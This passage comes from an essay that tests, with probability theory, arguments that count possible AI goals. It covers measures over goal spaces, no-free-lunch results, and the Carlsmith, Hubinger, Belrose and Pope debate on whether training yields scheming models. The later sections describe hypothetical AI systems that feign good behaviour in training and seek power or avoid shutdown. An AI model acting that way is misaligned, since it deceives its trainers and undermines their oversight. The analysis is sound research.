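2. Since the circle's size makes no difference, the probability of a long chord must be (1/2)^q for some positive number q. This rules out uniform angles.
3. Since the circle's position makes no difference, q must be 1, so the answer is 1/2.

Jaynes and a colleague tossed broom straws onto a five-inch circle, and 128 successful tosses fitted the predicted distribution of chord lengths. Jaynes explains that we should expect this result because any other distribution of straws would produce different patterns of chords on different circles, and a person who can't reliably hit one circle surely can't create those differences.

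Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, replies that the argument depends on tossing straws. We can also choose a chord by standing a stick on the edge of the circle and letting it fall. Moving the circle then has a different effect, because the stick must still start from its edge, and the same three symmetries give 1/3. When Drory tried this 700 times, the stick fell across the circle 363 times, and 123 of these chords (34%) were longer than a side of the triangle. Drory also derives Bertrand's answer of 1/4 from the same symmetries, but still considers symmetry arguments useful once we know how a chord is chosen.

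In *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, Gyenis and Rédei (2015) state the principle of indifference in terms of the Haar measure, which the symmetries of a space leave unchanged. On a circle, for example, rotations don't change the length of an arc, so arcs of equal length are equally probable. They interpret Bertrand's paradox as a proof that these probabilities can change when we relabel the possibilities.

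For goals, we have to decide which symmetries to require. If we treat the episode and the long run alike, replacing w with 1 − w should leave the distribution unchanged. A w below 0.1 is then as probable as a w above 0.9, so neither can have a probability above 1/2. This symmetry still allows any probability up to 1/2, and treating the two time spans alike is open to dispute.

A stronger symmetry determines the weighting but makes it improper. Suppose the agent trades off coins in the episode against its later survival, so that r depends on whether we measure survival in days or years. If we require the same weighting in any units, multiplying r by a constant must leave the weighting unchanged. The range from 1 to 2 must then have the same weight as the range from 1,000 to 2,000, and as every other doubling of r. There are infinitely many doublings, so the total weight is infinite and the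 probability that w is below 0.1 is undefined.

Jeffreys' prior gives the same distribution whichever coordinates we start from. Lindqvist and Taraldsen call it the most prominent example of a non-informative distribution. It is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the probabilities of the data are to a small change in the unknown number. Suppose the agent makes a fixed number of independent choices, and each serves the episode with probability w. The Fisher information is then proportional to 1/(w(1 − w)), so the angle t is uniform and the probability that w is below 0.1 is 0.20. But if we plan to watch only until the first choice that serves the episode, the Fisher information is 1/(w²(1 − w)). Jeffreys' prior then has infinite weight below w = 0.1 and finite weight above it. The distribution therefore depends on how we plan to observe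 the agent, even though its possible goals are the same.

*Ignorance and Indifference* (Norton, 2008) argues that complete ignorance isn't a probability distribution. On this view, if we know nothing about w, we should believe that it is below 0.1 to the same degree as that it is below 0.5, although the second range includes the first. *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* keeps the principle of indifference but restricts where it applies.

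### Coordinates from physics

The physics of a problem can determine which coordinates to use when symmetry does not. Norton gives three examples. A long steel beam with randomly distributed defects is equally likely to break in any two sections of the same length if the stress on it is uniform. If enough random factors disturb a dart, it is equally likely to hit any two parts of the board with the same area. A molecule of an ideal gas is equally likely to be in any two parts of its container with the same volume if no external field acts on it. In each case, our knowledge of the process justifies using length, area or volume as the measure.

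For goals, we would need similar knowledge about the process that produces them. Suppose training leaves one of a network's parameters uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If the network squares this parameter to get w, then √w is uniform, and the probability that w is below 0.1 is 0.32. If the network uses the parameter itself as w, the probability is 0.10.

A real network might determine w through many parameters. To calculate the probability that w is below 0.1, we would need to know how probable training makes each combination of parameter values and which w each combination produces. With that information, we would no longer need the principle of indifference to choose the coordinates.

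## Goals as functions over infinitely many outcomes

Suppose an agent will get one gold coin, and outcome n is that it gets the coin on day n. A goal is then a utility function with infinitely many coordinates, such as 0.9 for day 1, 0.2 for day 2, 0.7 for day 3, and so on without end. Probability distributions over such goals exist, but a small change in how we choose the distribution can change the probability that a goal has some property from 0 to 1.

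### Why there is no volume in infinitely many dimensions

In three dimensions, Lebesgue measure is ordinary volume. It is countably additive, shifting a set doesn't change its volume, and every ball has a positive, finite volume. For goals, a shift means adding a fixed amount to each outcome's utility, and the amount can differ between outcomes.

We also need a distance between goals. One option is to square the difference in utility for each outcome, add up the squares and take the square root. We keep only the goals at a finite distance from the zero goal, which gives every outcome a utility of 0. The remaining goals form a separable space, meaning that some countable set of goals in it comes arbitrarily close to every other goal in it.

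No measure on this space has all the properties of volume. Suppose a countably additive measure is unchanged by shifts and gives at least one ball a finite volume.

1. Choose the unit of utility so that a ball of radius 3 around the zero goal has a finite volume V.
2. Let gn be the goal that gives outcome n a utility of 2 and every other outcome 0. Any two of these goals are √(4 + 4), or about 2.83, apart.
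3. Put a ball of radius 1 around each gn. The balls don't overlap, because their centres are more than 2 apart. They all fit inside the ball of radius 3, because their centres are at distance 2 from the zero goal.
4. The small balls are shifted copies of one another, so they all have the same volume v. Any k of them have a total volume of kv, which can't exceed V. Since this is true for every k, v must be 0.
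5. Because the space is separable, countably many balls of radius 1 cover it. By countable additivity, the whole space has volume 0.

In three dimensions, the proof fails at the fourth step because a ball of radius 3 has only 27 times the volume of a ball of radius 1, so at most 27 of the smaller balls fit inside it without overlapping. In n dimensions, at most 3ⁿ fit, but there is no limit when the number of dimensions is infinite.

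The result holds in every separable infinite-dimensional normed space. A normed space is one whose members we can add and rescale, and in which each member has a length. Riesz's lemma, a standard result, gives infinitely many points that are far enough apart, and only the radii in the proof change.

The proof resembles the one for the infinite lottery, with balls in place of tickets, and we can avoid its conclusion in similar ways. If we measure a set by counting its goals, shifts don't change its size, but every ball has infinite size. If we require only finite additivity, some probability distributions are unchanged by shifts, but they give every ball probability 0. The remaining option is to drop the requirement that shifts leave probabilities unchanged.

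### Independent utilities

For countably many outcomes, we can draw each utility independently and uniformly from the numbers between 0 and 1. The probability that the first utility is below 0.5 and the second is below 0.2 is then 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and we can multiply in the same way for any finite number of outcomes. A standard theorem extends these values to a countably additive probability.

We can even make all the draws with one endless series of fair coin tosses. Tosses 1, 3, 5, … give the binary digits of the first utility, tosses 2, 6, 10, … those of the second, and tosses 4, 12, 20, … those of the third. Continuing this way uses every toss exactly once.

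This measure treats all outcomes alike, and it gives equal ranges of any one utility the same probability. But it gives zero probability to the set of goals close to any particular goal. For example, the probability that the first N utilities are all between 0.01 and 0.99 is 0.98ᴺ, which is about 13% for 100 outcomes, less than one in 500 million for 1,000, and approaches 0 as N grows.

The total can still be 1 because countably many small balls can't cover these goals, if we measure the distance between two goals by the largest difference in their utilities on any outcome. There are uncountably many goals whose utilities are all 0 or 1. Any two of them are at distance 1, so a ball of radius 1/4 contains at most one.

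If each outcome's utility is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, then with probability 1, the share of the first N outcomes with a utility above 0.9 approaches 10% as N grows. This follows from the strong law of large numbers, which Lopez-Wild's *Testing for Priors* states for tosses of a biased coin. Each outcome here is like a toss of a coin that lands heads 10% of the time.

The law depends on countable additivity. The probability that the share of the first N outcomes is off by more than one percentage point is at most 2e^(−N/5,000). Countable additivity lets us add up these bounds for every N from 100,000 onwards, and the total is less than one in 40,000. So from the 100,000th outcome onwards, the share will almost certainly stay between 9% and 11%. The same method works for any margin, however small.

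The 10% is a natural density. The law holds for any order of the outcomes that we fix before drawing the utilities, but if we reorder them afterwards, we can get any density from 0 to 1.

The agent also almost surely has no best outcome, because for every outcome infinitely many others are better. The probability that the first N utilities are all below 0.999 is 0.999ᴺ, which approaches 0 as N grows. The same argument works for any other number below 1, so the utilities almost surely come arbitrarily close to 1. But each one has probability 0 of being exactly 1, so by countable additivity the probability that any of them is exactly 1 is also 0.

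This seems to make an extremely strong case for long-run goals. Suppose the training episode lasts ten days. The highest of the first ten utilities is almost surely below 1, so infinitely many later days have higher utilities. With probability 1, the agent therefore prefers some coin after the episode to every coin within it.

We can reverse this result by changing the ranges. If we draw the utility for day n uniformly between 0 and 1/2ⁿ, every coin after day 10 is worth at most 1/2¹¹, or about 1/2,000. The agent can prefer a later coin to all ten coins in the episode only if all ten are worth less than 1/2¹¹. The probability of this is 1/2⁵⁵, or about one in 36 quadrillion. Both distributions draw the utilities independently and uniformly, and they differ only in the range we choose for each day.

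### Two measures that never overlap

The choice of coordinates matters even if every utility runs from 0 to 1. Suppose we draw the square roots of the utilities uniformly instead of the utilities themselves. Each utility then has a probability of about 5.1% of being above 0.9, because its square root must be above about 0.949. By the strong law, it is almost sure that about 5.1% of outcomes have a utility above 0.9.

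A single goal can't have a limiting share of both 10% and 5.1%. The set of goals with a share of 10% therefore has probability 1 under the first measure and 0 under the second, and the reverse holds for goals with a share of 5.1%. With finitely many outcomes, any set with probability 0 under one measure also has probability 0 under the other, but the measures overlap less as the number of outcomes grows.

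| Number of outcomes | Probability that more than 7.5% have utility above 0.9, if utilities are uniform | The same probability, if square roots are uniform |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 99.6% | less than 0.1% |
| Infinitely many | 100% | 0% |

Even a tiny change of coordinates has this effect. If we raise each utility to the power 1.001 and draw the result uniformly, the share is about 10.01% instead of 10%, so the new measure also gives probability 0 to the set of goals that has probability 1 under the first measure.

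The claim that "almost all" utility functions have some property can therefore be true under one measure and false under another that looks nearly identical. Averaging the two measures doesn't help much, because the resulting probabilities depend on the weights we choose. With equal weights, for example, the goals with a share of 10% have probability 1/2.

### A continuum of outcomes

Suppose an agent could get a coin at any moment of a year, so there are uncountably many possible outcomes. If we label each moment with a number t from 0 to 1, a goal is a function f, where f(t) is the utility of getting the coin at time t.

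In the 2024 debate about counting arguments, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considered a uniform distribution over functions that assign a real number to each state of the world. Greenblatt called uniform sampling from such a space "extremely, extremely cursed for analysis related reasons" unless we add constraints, and doubted that it makes sense. (Analysis is the branch of mathematics that deals with limits and integrals.) Greenblatt also doubted that any serious argument about AI had relied on such a distribution, since these arguments usually refer to complexity and bits. Hubinger also rejected counting functions and preferred to count the parameter settings that produce them.

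The number line has no uniform distribution, so if a utility can be any real number, the problem arises even with a single outcome. If utilities are limited to between 0 and 1, we can still draw the utility f(t) of each outcome t independently, and the theorem that gave us a probability for countably many outcomes also applies here. But the resulting functions are too irregular to average.

To see why, suppose we want the average utility of a coin over the year. If we draw utilities for 100 moments, their average has a standard deviation of about 0.03 around 1/2. For 10,000 moments, the standard deviation is about 0.003. With a continuum of moments, the average would have to be exactly 1/2 over the year and over every shorter interval. A function with this property must equal 1/2 at almost every moment. But the utility drawn at any given moment has an 80% chance of differing from 1/2 by more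 than 0.1.

*No-Free-Lunch theorems in the continuum* (Alabert, Berti and colleagues, 2015) proves a general version of this. A random function is called measurable if it satisfies a technical condition that lets us calculate such averages and their probabilities. If a measurable random function has independent values, then its value at almost every t is certain before the draw. The proof calculates the variance of the function's integral by integrating the covariance of f(s) and f(t), which measures how far they vary together, over all pairs of moments s and t. Independent values have a covariance of 0 unless s = t, and the pairs with s = t form a diagonal line with no area, so the variance is 0.

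An agent needs to average utilities to choose between risky options. For example, if the agent will get a coin at a random moment in the first half of the year, its expected utility is the average of f over that half. If the value of f at each moment is drawn independently, this average has no usable value.

### No free lunch

Theorems about search lead to a similar conclusion without assuming that the values are independent. Suppose we look for outcomes with high utility by trying them one at a time. After trying each one, we see its utility and choose another we haven't tried. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that if there are finitely many outcomes and finitely many possible utilities, and every function assigning utilities to outcomes is equally probable, then all search methods do equally well on average. This is called a "no free lunch" theorem.

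For example, with three outcomes and utilities of 0 or 1, there are eight functions. One method tries outcome 1 and then outcome 2. Another tries outcome 1, then outcome 2 if the first utility was 1 and outcome 3 if it was 0. With either method, the observed utilities are 00, 01, 10 and 11 for two functions each. The utilities already observed don't help predict the next one, so using them to choose the next outcome has no advantage over following a fixed order.

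Anne Auger and Olivier Teytaud studied the continuous case in 2007 and 2010, and concluded that no such theorem holds there. Alabert and colleagues agree with the theorem behind this conclusion, though they find a gap in its proof, and they show that it depends on its conditions. They say that a random function has the no-free-lunch property if, after any number of tries, the utilities seen have the same probabilities under every search method. Two kinds of random function on a continuum have this property:

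- Functions whose values are independent draws from the same distribution. Auger and Teytaud exclude these by requiring measurability.
- Constant functions, for which we draw one number and use it as the utility of every outcome. Auger and Teytaud exclude these with another condition, that the function has a "proper median".

So what fails is the combination of the no-free-lunch property with measurability, except in the constant case. Alabert and colleagues prove this for random functions whose values have finite variance, which includes all utilities between 0 and 1:

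1. One search can start at s and another at t. If the first utility they see has the same probabilities, f(s) and f(t) must have the same distribution.
2. One search can start with any two different moments, and another with any other two. Every pair of different moments must therefore have the same covariance.
3. If the function is measurable, the covariance of f(s) and f(t) approaches the variance as s and t get closer together.
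4. Since the covariance is the same for every pair, it equals the variance even for moments that are far apart. The utilities are then perfectly correlated, so f(s) = f(t) with probability 1.

This proof requires that the searches match on every measure of performance. A weaker property might be enough if we care only about the best utility found, but Alabert and colleagues leave that case open.

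*Continuous Lunches Are Not Free* (Vose, 2015) objects to the measurability requirement itself. It relies on an earlier theorem that search methods do equally well over a set of functions exactly when the set is closed under permutation, meaning that rearranging the outcomes of any function in the set gives a function that is also in the set. The theorem holds for continuous domains too.

A set of measurable functions on a continuum of moments can be closed under permutation of those moments only if each function is constant apart from a set of moments with total length 0. For example, a function that is 1 in the first half of the year and 0 in the second is measurable. But we can rearrange the moments so that the function is 1 exactly on a nonmeasurable set, which has no defined length, so the rearranged function is not measurable.

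Vose calls measurability an artificial constraint, while Alabert and colleagues consider it very natural for a continuum with its usual order and lengths. They also define the no-free-lunch property differently. In an example from Alabert and colleagues, a fair coin toss sets each value to 0 or 1, except at one moment, where 0 has probability 2/3. The set of possible functions is closed under permutation, but a search that starts at that moment is more likely to find a 0 first than one that starts elsewhere. For goals, a good reason to require measurability is that an agent needs it to calculate expected utilities. A usable distribution over goals that aren't constant must then relate the utilities of some outcomes more closely than those of others.

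### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process does this by assuming a covariance for every pair of outcomes. The utilities of any finite number of outcomes then have a joint normal distribution. Suppose each utility has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with positive numbers for outcomes the agent wants and negative ones for outcomes it wants to avoid. A common choice for the covariance of two outcomes at a distance d is

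K(d) = e^(−d²/(2ℓ²)),

where ℓ is a number called the length scale. At a distance of ℓ the covariance is 0.61, and at 3ℓ it is only 0.01. Nearby moments therefore have similar utilities, and the function is smooth enough to average.

Unlike independent draws, a Gaussian process lets us learn about the utility of one outcome from the utility of another. Suppose we learn from training that the agent assigns a utility of 2 to getting a coin today. The utility of getting a coin in one year then has a normal distribution with mean 2K and variance 1 − K², where K is the covariance at a distance of one year. The probability that the agent also wants the later coin depends on the length scale.

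| Length scale | Probability that a coin in one year has positive utility |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% |
| 6 months | 61% |
| 1 year | 94% |
| 2 years | more than 99.9% |

Other covariances give even more extreme answers. If K(d) = cos(πd), with d in years, utilities one year apart are exact opposites, so an agent that wants the earlier coin is certain to want to avoid the later one. To choose a covariance, we have to say how an agent's interest in one moment relates to its interest in another, which is much of what we wanted to know about its goal.

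Statisticians face a similar difficulty when they put a prior on the set of all probability distributions over the number line, because specifying such a prior generally takes infinitely many numbers. Lopez-Wild argues that nobody has beliefs precise enough to supply them. Statisticians usually supply a few numbers themselves and use methods that fix the rest for mathematical convenience, so the prior only partly represents their beliefs.

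Lopez-Wild suggests choosing a prior by starting from what would surprise us. We write a program that lists longer and longer sequences we don't expect to see, then look for priors that give those sequences rapidly shrinking probabilities. Lopez-Wild proves that for every such test, at least one computable prior passes, but many can. Suppose we record whether an agent wants a coin each day, and would be surprised only if it never wanted one after day 10. A prior that gives the agent an independent 50% chance of wanting a coin each day passes the test, and so does one with a 99% chance.

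## What remains of arguments that count AI goals

The proofs so far are about infinite sets, and someone who argues by counting AI goals might reply that real systems never involve infinitely many of anything. A computer has finite memory, and we can describe most decisions with a finite number of outcomes. With finitely many possibilities, equal probabilities satisfy the axioms.

### Random goals with finitely many outcomes

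The philosophers J. Dmitri Gallow and Christian Tarsney have each worked out what we could predict about an agent with a random goal if there were only finitely many outcomes. Both study instrumental convergence, the claim that many different goals give an agent reason to seek the same things, such as survival, resources or power. Counting arguments about scheming rely on a version of this claim, because a goal leads to scheming only if power would help achieve it.

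Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* imagines an agent with a number for each possible world that measures how well the world satisfies its desires. There are finitely many worlds, but the numbers can be any real numbers, so there is no uniform distribution over them. Gallow instead calls the desires random if they meet three conditions. First, every world has the same expected number. Second, each number is as likely to be a given amount above this expectation as the same amount below it. Third, learning the numbers for some worlds doesn't change the probabilities for the others.

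Gallow proves that, for any two options with different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour each one. Comparing the sizes of these two sets gives no prediction, as with the W and B goals. But the three conditions imply that the agent is equally likely to prefer either option.

With three or more options, the agent can be more likely to choose one than another. Suppose the numbers all have the same normal distribution, and no world could result from more than one option. An option is then more likely to be best if it leaves less to chance. For example, suppose one option leads to a single known world, while each of two others is equally likely to lead to any of a million worlds. The expected utility of each uncertain option is an average of a million numbers, so it hardly varies. The certain option is best about half the time, when its world is better than average, and each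 of the others is best about a quarter of the time. Gallow proves that in such a choice among n options, each has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being chosen.

Gallow also finds that agents with random desires tend to preserve those desires in many decisions, and tend to prefer options that allow more choices later. But an option that allows more choices can also put the agent's survival at risk. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which offers the same choice again if the agent survives. An agent with random desires is more likely to play than to take the safe option. Gallow concludes that the convergence thesis is mostly false, but doesn't calculate how often such an agent would seek power across all decisions, because there is no natural way to spread probability over decisions.

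Gallow's even odds between two options also depend on the scale we use. Suppose one option leads to world 1, and the other leads to world 2 or world 3 with equal probability. If we set each world's utility by drawing a number uniformly between 0 and 1 and raising it to a very high power, the highest utility is usually far above the other two. The agent then prefers the first option only if world 1 has the highest utility, which has a probability of about 1/3.

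Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, limits utilities to the range from 0 to 1, so each goal is a point in the cube [0,1]ⁿ. This space has a uniform distribution, but Tarsney doesn't assume it. The results hold for every distribution that meets three conditions:

- Swapping the utilities of any two outcomes leaves all probabilities unchanged.
- Every set of goals with a positive volume has a positive probability.
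- The probability that the agent is indifferent between all outcomes is 0.

Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. If one position offers everything a second does and something more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first extends the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

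Most real options open up some possibilities and close off others, so these results don't apply to them directly. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all positions by power correctly predicts, for every such distribution, which of two positions a random agent is more likely to choose. The proof compares two kinds of power over three outcomes. The first position lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving the others with a probability of 1/2 each. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to 3/5, leaving the others with 1/5 each. An agent that dislikes just one outcome prefers the first position, and an agent that likes just one prefers the second.

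In general, the agent prefers to rule out an outcome if it values its middle outcome more than a third of the way from its worst to its best. The probability of this depends on the coordinates, even if we draw the three utilities independently from the same distribution.

| What we draw uniformly between 0 and 1 | Probability that the agent prefers to rule out an outcome |
|---|---|
| Utilities | 67% |
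| Square roots of the utilities | 53% |
| Tenth roots of the utilities | 18% |

All three distributions meet Tarsney's conditions, which is why those conditions can't tell us which position the agent will probably choose.

### How many outcomes to count

These models are much easier to build with finitely many outcomes. Some outcome is always best or tied for best, and the goal space has a volume, which Tarsney's second condition requires. But the results can still change if we divide the same possibilities into a different number of outcomes.

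Suppose an agent will get one gold coin on some day this year, and training covers the first ten days. If each day is an outcome and all outcomes are equally likely to be the agent's favourite, the probability that the favourite comes after training is 355/365, or 97%. If we instead treat the 355 days after training as a single outcome, the probability is 1/11, or 9%.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds the same problem in a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues that most reward functions favour keeping options open. To define "most" for a finite set of states, Turner and colleagues take a reward function, reassign its rewards to the states in every possible way, and count how many of the resulting functions favour each option. They often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, so most of these functions favour avoiding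 shutdown.

Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent might, for example, count sheep. The agent can move around there but never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that, on most reward functions, entering it is at least as likely to be optimal as staying out. We could object that a sensible agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much the same. Thorstad sympathizes, but points out that this objection gives up the way of counting that led to the conclusion about shutdown.

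### Equal weight for every parameter setting

The finite set of parameter settings that Carlsmith mentions doesn't depend on how we describe outcomes, and we could give each setting the same probability. How likely the parameters are to be large or small would then depend on how the computer stores numbers.

A common format stores each number in 32 bits, with one for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the scale, and 23 for the digits. There are 255 scales for ordinary numbers, each with 2²³ (about 8.4 million) positive bit patterns. Every scale except the smallest covers one doubling, such as 1 to 2 or 2 to 4. The range from 1 to 2 therefore has as many patterns as the range from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2¹⁰¹.

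Of these 255 scales, 127 are below 1. So if every pattern is equally likely, a positive parameter has a 127/255 chance, or 49.8%, of being below 1. If we instead spread the probability evenly between 0 and the largest number in this format, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, that chance is about 3 in 10³⁹. If we used the same 32 bits to store whole numbers, 0 would be the only non-negative number below 1.

Giving equal weight to each pattern is almost the same as giving equal weight to each doubling. This is again a choice of coordinates, as it was for the weight w, but here an engineer made it when designing the format. Nobody starts training from such a distribution, because about a quarter of the positive parameters would be above 10¹⁹.

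### The counting argument for memorising

Another finite example shows that a uniform distribution can exist and still make terrible predictions. Belrose and Quintin Pope, who wrote the reply to Carlsmith for AI Optimists, present it as a parody of the strict counting argument. A network that generalises must compute a fairly specific function, while one that only memorises its training data can do almost anything with new inputs. By this reasoning, there are "more" networks that memorise, so we should expect training to produce one of them.

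Their example is a network that learned to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000² = 100,000,000 possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 possible functions from pairs to sums, a number with about 430 million digits. The network trained on 992 pairs, and 19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) functions give the correct sum for all of them.

If all these functions are equally probable, each of the 19,999 sums is equally likely for a new pair, so a typical function adds only about 5,000 of the nearly 100 million new pairs correctly. The probability that a function gets more than half of them right is roughly 1 in 10 to the power of 185 million, yet networks trained on this problem generalise.

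Belrose and Pope consider whether such networks might be unable to compute the bad functions. They cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained networks to do well on the training data and badly on everything else. These networks were almost perfect on the training data but did little better than chance on new data, and their parameter settings were usually close to those of networks that generalised. Ordinary training passed near many of these bad settings but still reached a setting with 98.5% accuracy on new data. If the counting argument were right, larger networks should also generalise worse, but Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually generalise better.

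This failure came from assuming that training is equally likely to produce any function that fits the data. The impossibility results don't explain the failure, because the set of functions is finite.

### Counting algorithms or parameters

Hubinger would rather count parameter settings or algorithms, as in the argument about random bits. Counting settings can give different results from counting functions. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by two parameters, each of which is 0 or 1. It can compute only two functions, one that returns 0 and one that returns the input unchanged. Each has a share of 1/2 if we count functions, but the first has a share of 3/4 if we count settings, because three of the four settings include a 0.

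If simple functions have many more settings than complicated ones, counting settings predicts that networks will generalise. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in a comment on the reply that such counting still supports the worry about goals. "The goal is helpfulness" takes more text to specify than "The goal is" followed by whatever is in the computer's memory. The shorter specification covers a huge variety of goals, about anything from aardvarks to abacuses. Byrnes thinks all of these goals fit the training data, because a sufficiently capable agent with any of them would behave well in training so that it could pursue that goal later.

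This breaks the parallel with memorising, where most functions that fit the data need a lot of extra detail. But Byrnes's argument assumes that the system has a place where we can put any goal, and that it is capable of scheming. Byrnes accepts that counting arguments provide negligible evidence if this kind of scheming is impossible for other reasons.

Belrose and Pope reject the first assumption. They discuss the philosopher Michael Huemer's proposal to apply the principle of indifference only to the more fundamental of two variables. If X explains Y, we should spread probability evenly over X and calculate the probabilities for Y from that. This would favour counting goals rather than behaviours if a network had a separate "goal slot" that controlled its behaviour. Belrose and Pope think a network instead learns many habits that depend on context, and that a goal is just our summary of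 them. A separate slot would be inefficient, because the network would have to keep information that is useful only for goals it doesn't have.

The parameters explain both the goals and the behaviour, so Huemer's rule seems to favour counting parameters, regardless of who is right about the goal slot. But training explains the parameters, so applying the rule consistently means asking how training works.

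Another commenter on the reply asks what counting adds if we have to weight the possibilities anyway. Suppose a coin of unknown bias lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Almost every possible value for the bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that it is close to 0.6. The commenter also describes a video-game agent trained to collect a coin that was always at the right edge of the level. The agent learned to go right instead, but moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed this. Many strange rules would also have matched the altered levels, but the agent learned the intended one. This is evidence against the claim that trained agents usually learn one of the strange rules. It is weaker evidence about scheming, since such an agent can't make plans to deceive its trainers.

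### The distribution that training produces

We could avoid choosing a measure by using the probabilities that initialisation and training produce. A network starts from random parameters drawn from a known distribution, and training then changes them. In principle, we could run this process many times and count how often it produces each kind of goal.

The impossibility results don't rule out a probability distribution over goals that comes from how an AI is trained. Such a distribution doesn't depend on how we list or label the goals. It does depend on the starting distribution the engineers choose, but that choice is part of the system, like the weighting of a die.

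Belrose thinks this approach is correct but wouldn't call it a counting argument. It uses the distribution that generates the initial parameters rather than giving equal weight to equal volumes of parameter space, so it doesn't appeal to indifference. Hubinger is willing to count over the actual parameter space but doesn't think we understand it well enough to do so effectively.

Under the principle of indifference, we assign goals equal probabilities because we don't know which ones training favours. We would need to know that to calculate how likely training is to produce each goal.

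Some evidence about the starting distribution is available. Carlsmith cites Chris Mingard's discussion of experiments in which randomly initialised networks computed simple functions more often than complicated ones. Mingard connects this with a theorem called the Levin bound, which says that a function f has a probability of at most

2^(−K(f) + c),

where K(f) is the length of the shortest program for f and c is a constant that doesn't depend on f. Carlsmith suspects that the theorem says little, because we can always give short codes to whatever is probable. The experiments are more informative because they measure simplicity separately from probability. But a bias towards simple functions doesn't tell us whether the network will have a W goal or a B goal.

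Training could also outweigh a very lopsided starting distribution. Carlsmith imagines 2¹⁰⁰ goals that lead to scheming for every goal that doesn't, all equally probable at first. If each step of training halves the odds of a scheming goal, the odds are even after 100 steps and 1,024 to 1 against scheming after 110. Training a very large model could involve more than a million steps, according to Carlsmith's rough understanding. The 2¹⁰⁰ is invented, and more steps make scheming less likely only if something in training favours the other goals. If both kinds of goal earn full reward, training might still favour the other goals because scheming requires extra reasoning.

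Thorstad makes a similar point about permuting an agent's values. Suppose a person values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. If we reassign these four numbers in every possible way, a crime gets the highest number in three quarters of cases. Adding more crimes to the list would raise this share, but it wouldn't make the person any more likely to have grown up valuing one. To know how easily the person could have had different values, we have to know how people acquire values.

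In May 2026, participants in a discussion of counting arguments on LessWrong, an online forum, took up the same issue. One argued that, of all the parameter settings of an enormous network that would produce a superintelligent system, only a vanishingly small fraction would produce one friendly to humans. Another thought parameter settings were a more reasonable starting point than random programs, but compared counting them to counting DNA sequences. Of all the sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a tiny fraction would give it legs. Legs are still common, because evolution doesn't sample sequences at random.

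### Arguments without an exact measure

Carlsmith's hazy counting argument is that a model could become a schemer in "lots of ways" and still earn high reward, so we should give scheming substantial weight unless we have a strong reason to think training won't select it. The argument includes no claim about what share of all goals would lead to scheming. Carlsmith contrasts scheming with the possibility that a model does well in training because it wants the laboratory's staff to get raises, which we needn't take as seriously because it requires a very specific goal.

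Carlsmith calls the argument unprincipled and informal, but estimates an overall probability of about 25% that ordinary training would produce a schemer, if the system is goal-directed and capable enough to scheme. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

The impossibility results don't refute the hazy argument, because it doesn't need equal probabilities or a limiting share. But they do show that the number of ways to become a schemer isn't enough to give scheming substantial weight. If there are 20 independent ways, each with a probability of 1%, the probability that at least one occurs is about 18%. If there are infinitely many ways, with probabilities of 1/2,000, 1/4,000, 1/8,000 and so on, that probability is at most 0.1%. The argument therefore needs some reason to think that the individual ways, or scheming as a whole, aren't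 extremely improbable.

Belrose and Pope answer it with a parody: a network could memorise its data in lots of ways, so we should give substantial weight to the possibility that it will. They point out that we now have a great deal of evidence against this conclusion. But someone who had never seen a trained network could reasonably have taken the possibility seriously, then changed their mind after seeing the evidence. The parody therefore shows that evidence about training can override a hazy argument, but not that the argument was worthless before we had such evidence.

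Other defenders make a stronger claim without committing to one measure. A commenter on the reply by AI Optimists accepts that we always need a measure, but argues that AI systems would care about different things from humans on every measure that seems reasonable. In the 2026 discussion, someone similarly argued that friendly goals would occupy a small share of almost any space of possibilities unless we built in very specific information. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments.

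This objection is correct if the claim is that most measures agree. If a measure gives the B goals a total probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, we can multiply the probability of each B goal by (1 − p)/p and that of each W goal by p/(1 − p). The B goals then have a total probability of 1 − p, and repeating the step restores the original measure. The step therefore pairs every measure that gives the B goals more than half the probability with one that gives them less than half. The same pairing works for friendly and unfriendly goals. To say that most measures give one side more than half the probability, we would need a measure on the set of measures.

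A claim about every reasonable measure doesn't depend on counting goals if we state which measures are reasonable and prove the claim for all of them. Tarsney does this for the choice between a position and a more powerful one that includes everything the first offers. No one has yet done it for the claim about unfriendly goals. Its defenders would have to define the class of measures and explain why it excludes those that reflect what the trainers reward. Training is meant to supply the kind of specific information that the measures in this class leave out. The defender in the 2026 discussion partly accepted this, saying that counting provides some information but that almost all the work is finding out how training changes the distribution.

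The post's author preferred not to give a single probability when we know so little about the process. The defender replied with a bet in which we win a billion dollars if superintelligent AI doesn't kill everyone and pay one cent if it does. Refusing would seem absurd, but the bet is favourable only if the probability of winning is above about one in 100 billion. The author replied that one could refuse bets near even odds and accept more lopsided ones, which amounts to using a range of probabilities. If we allowed every possible measure, the range would run from 0 to 1, and we couldn't say that even this bet was worth taking. To accept it, we need some reason to rule out the measures on which survival is almost impossible.
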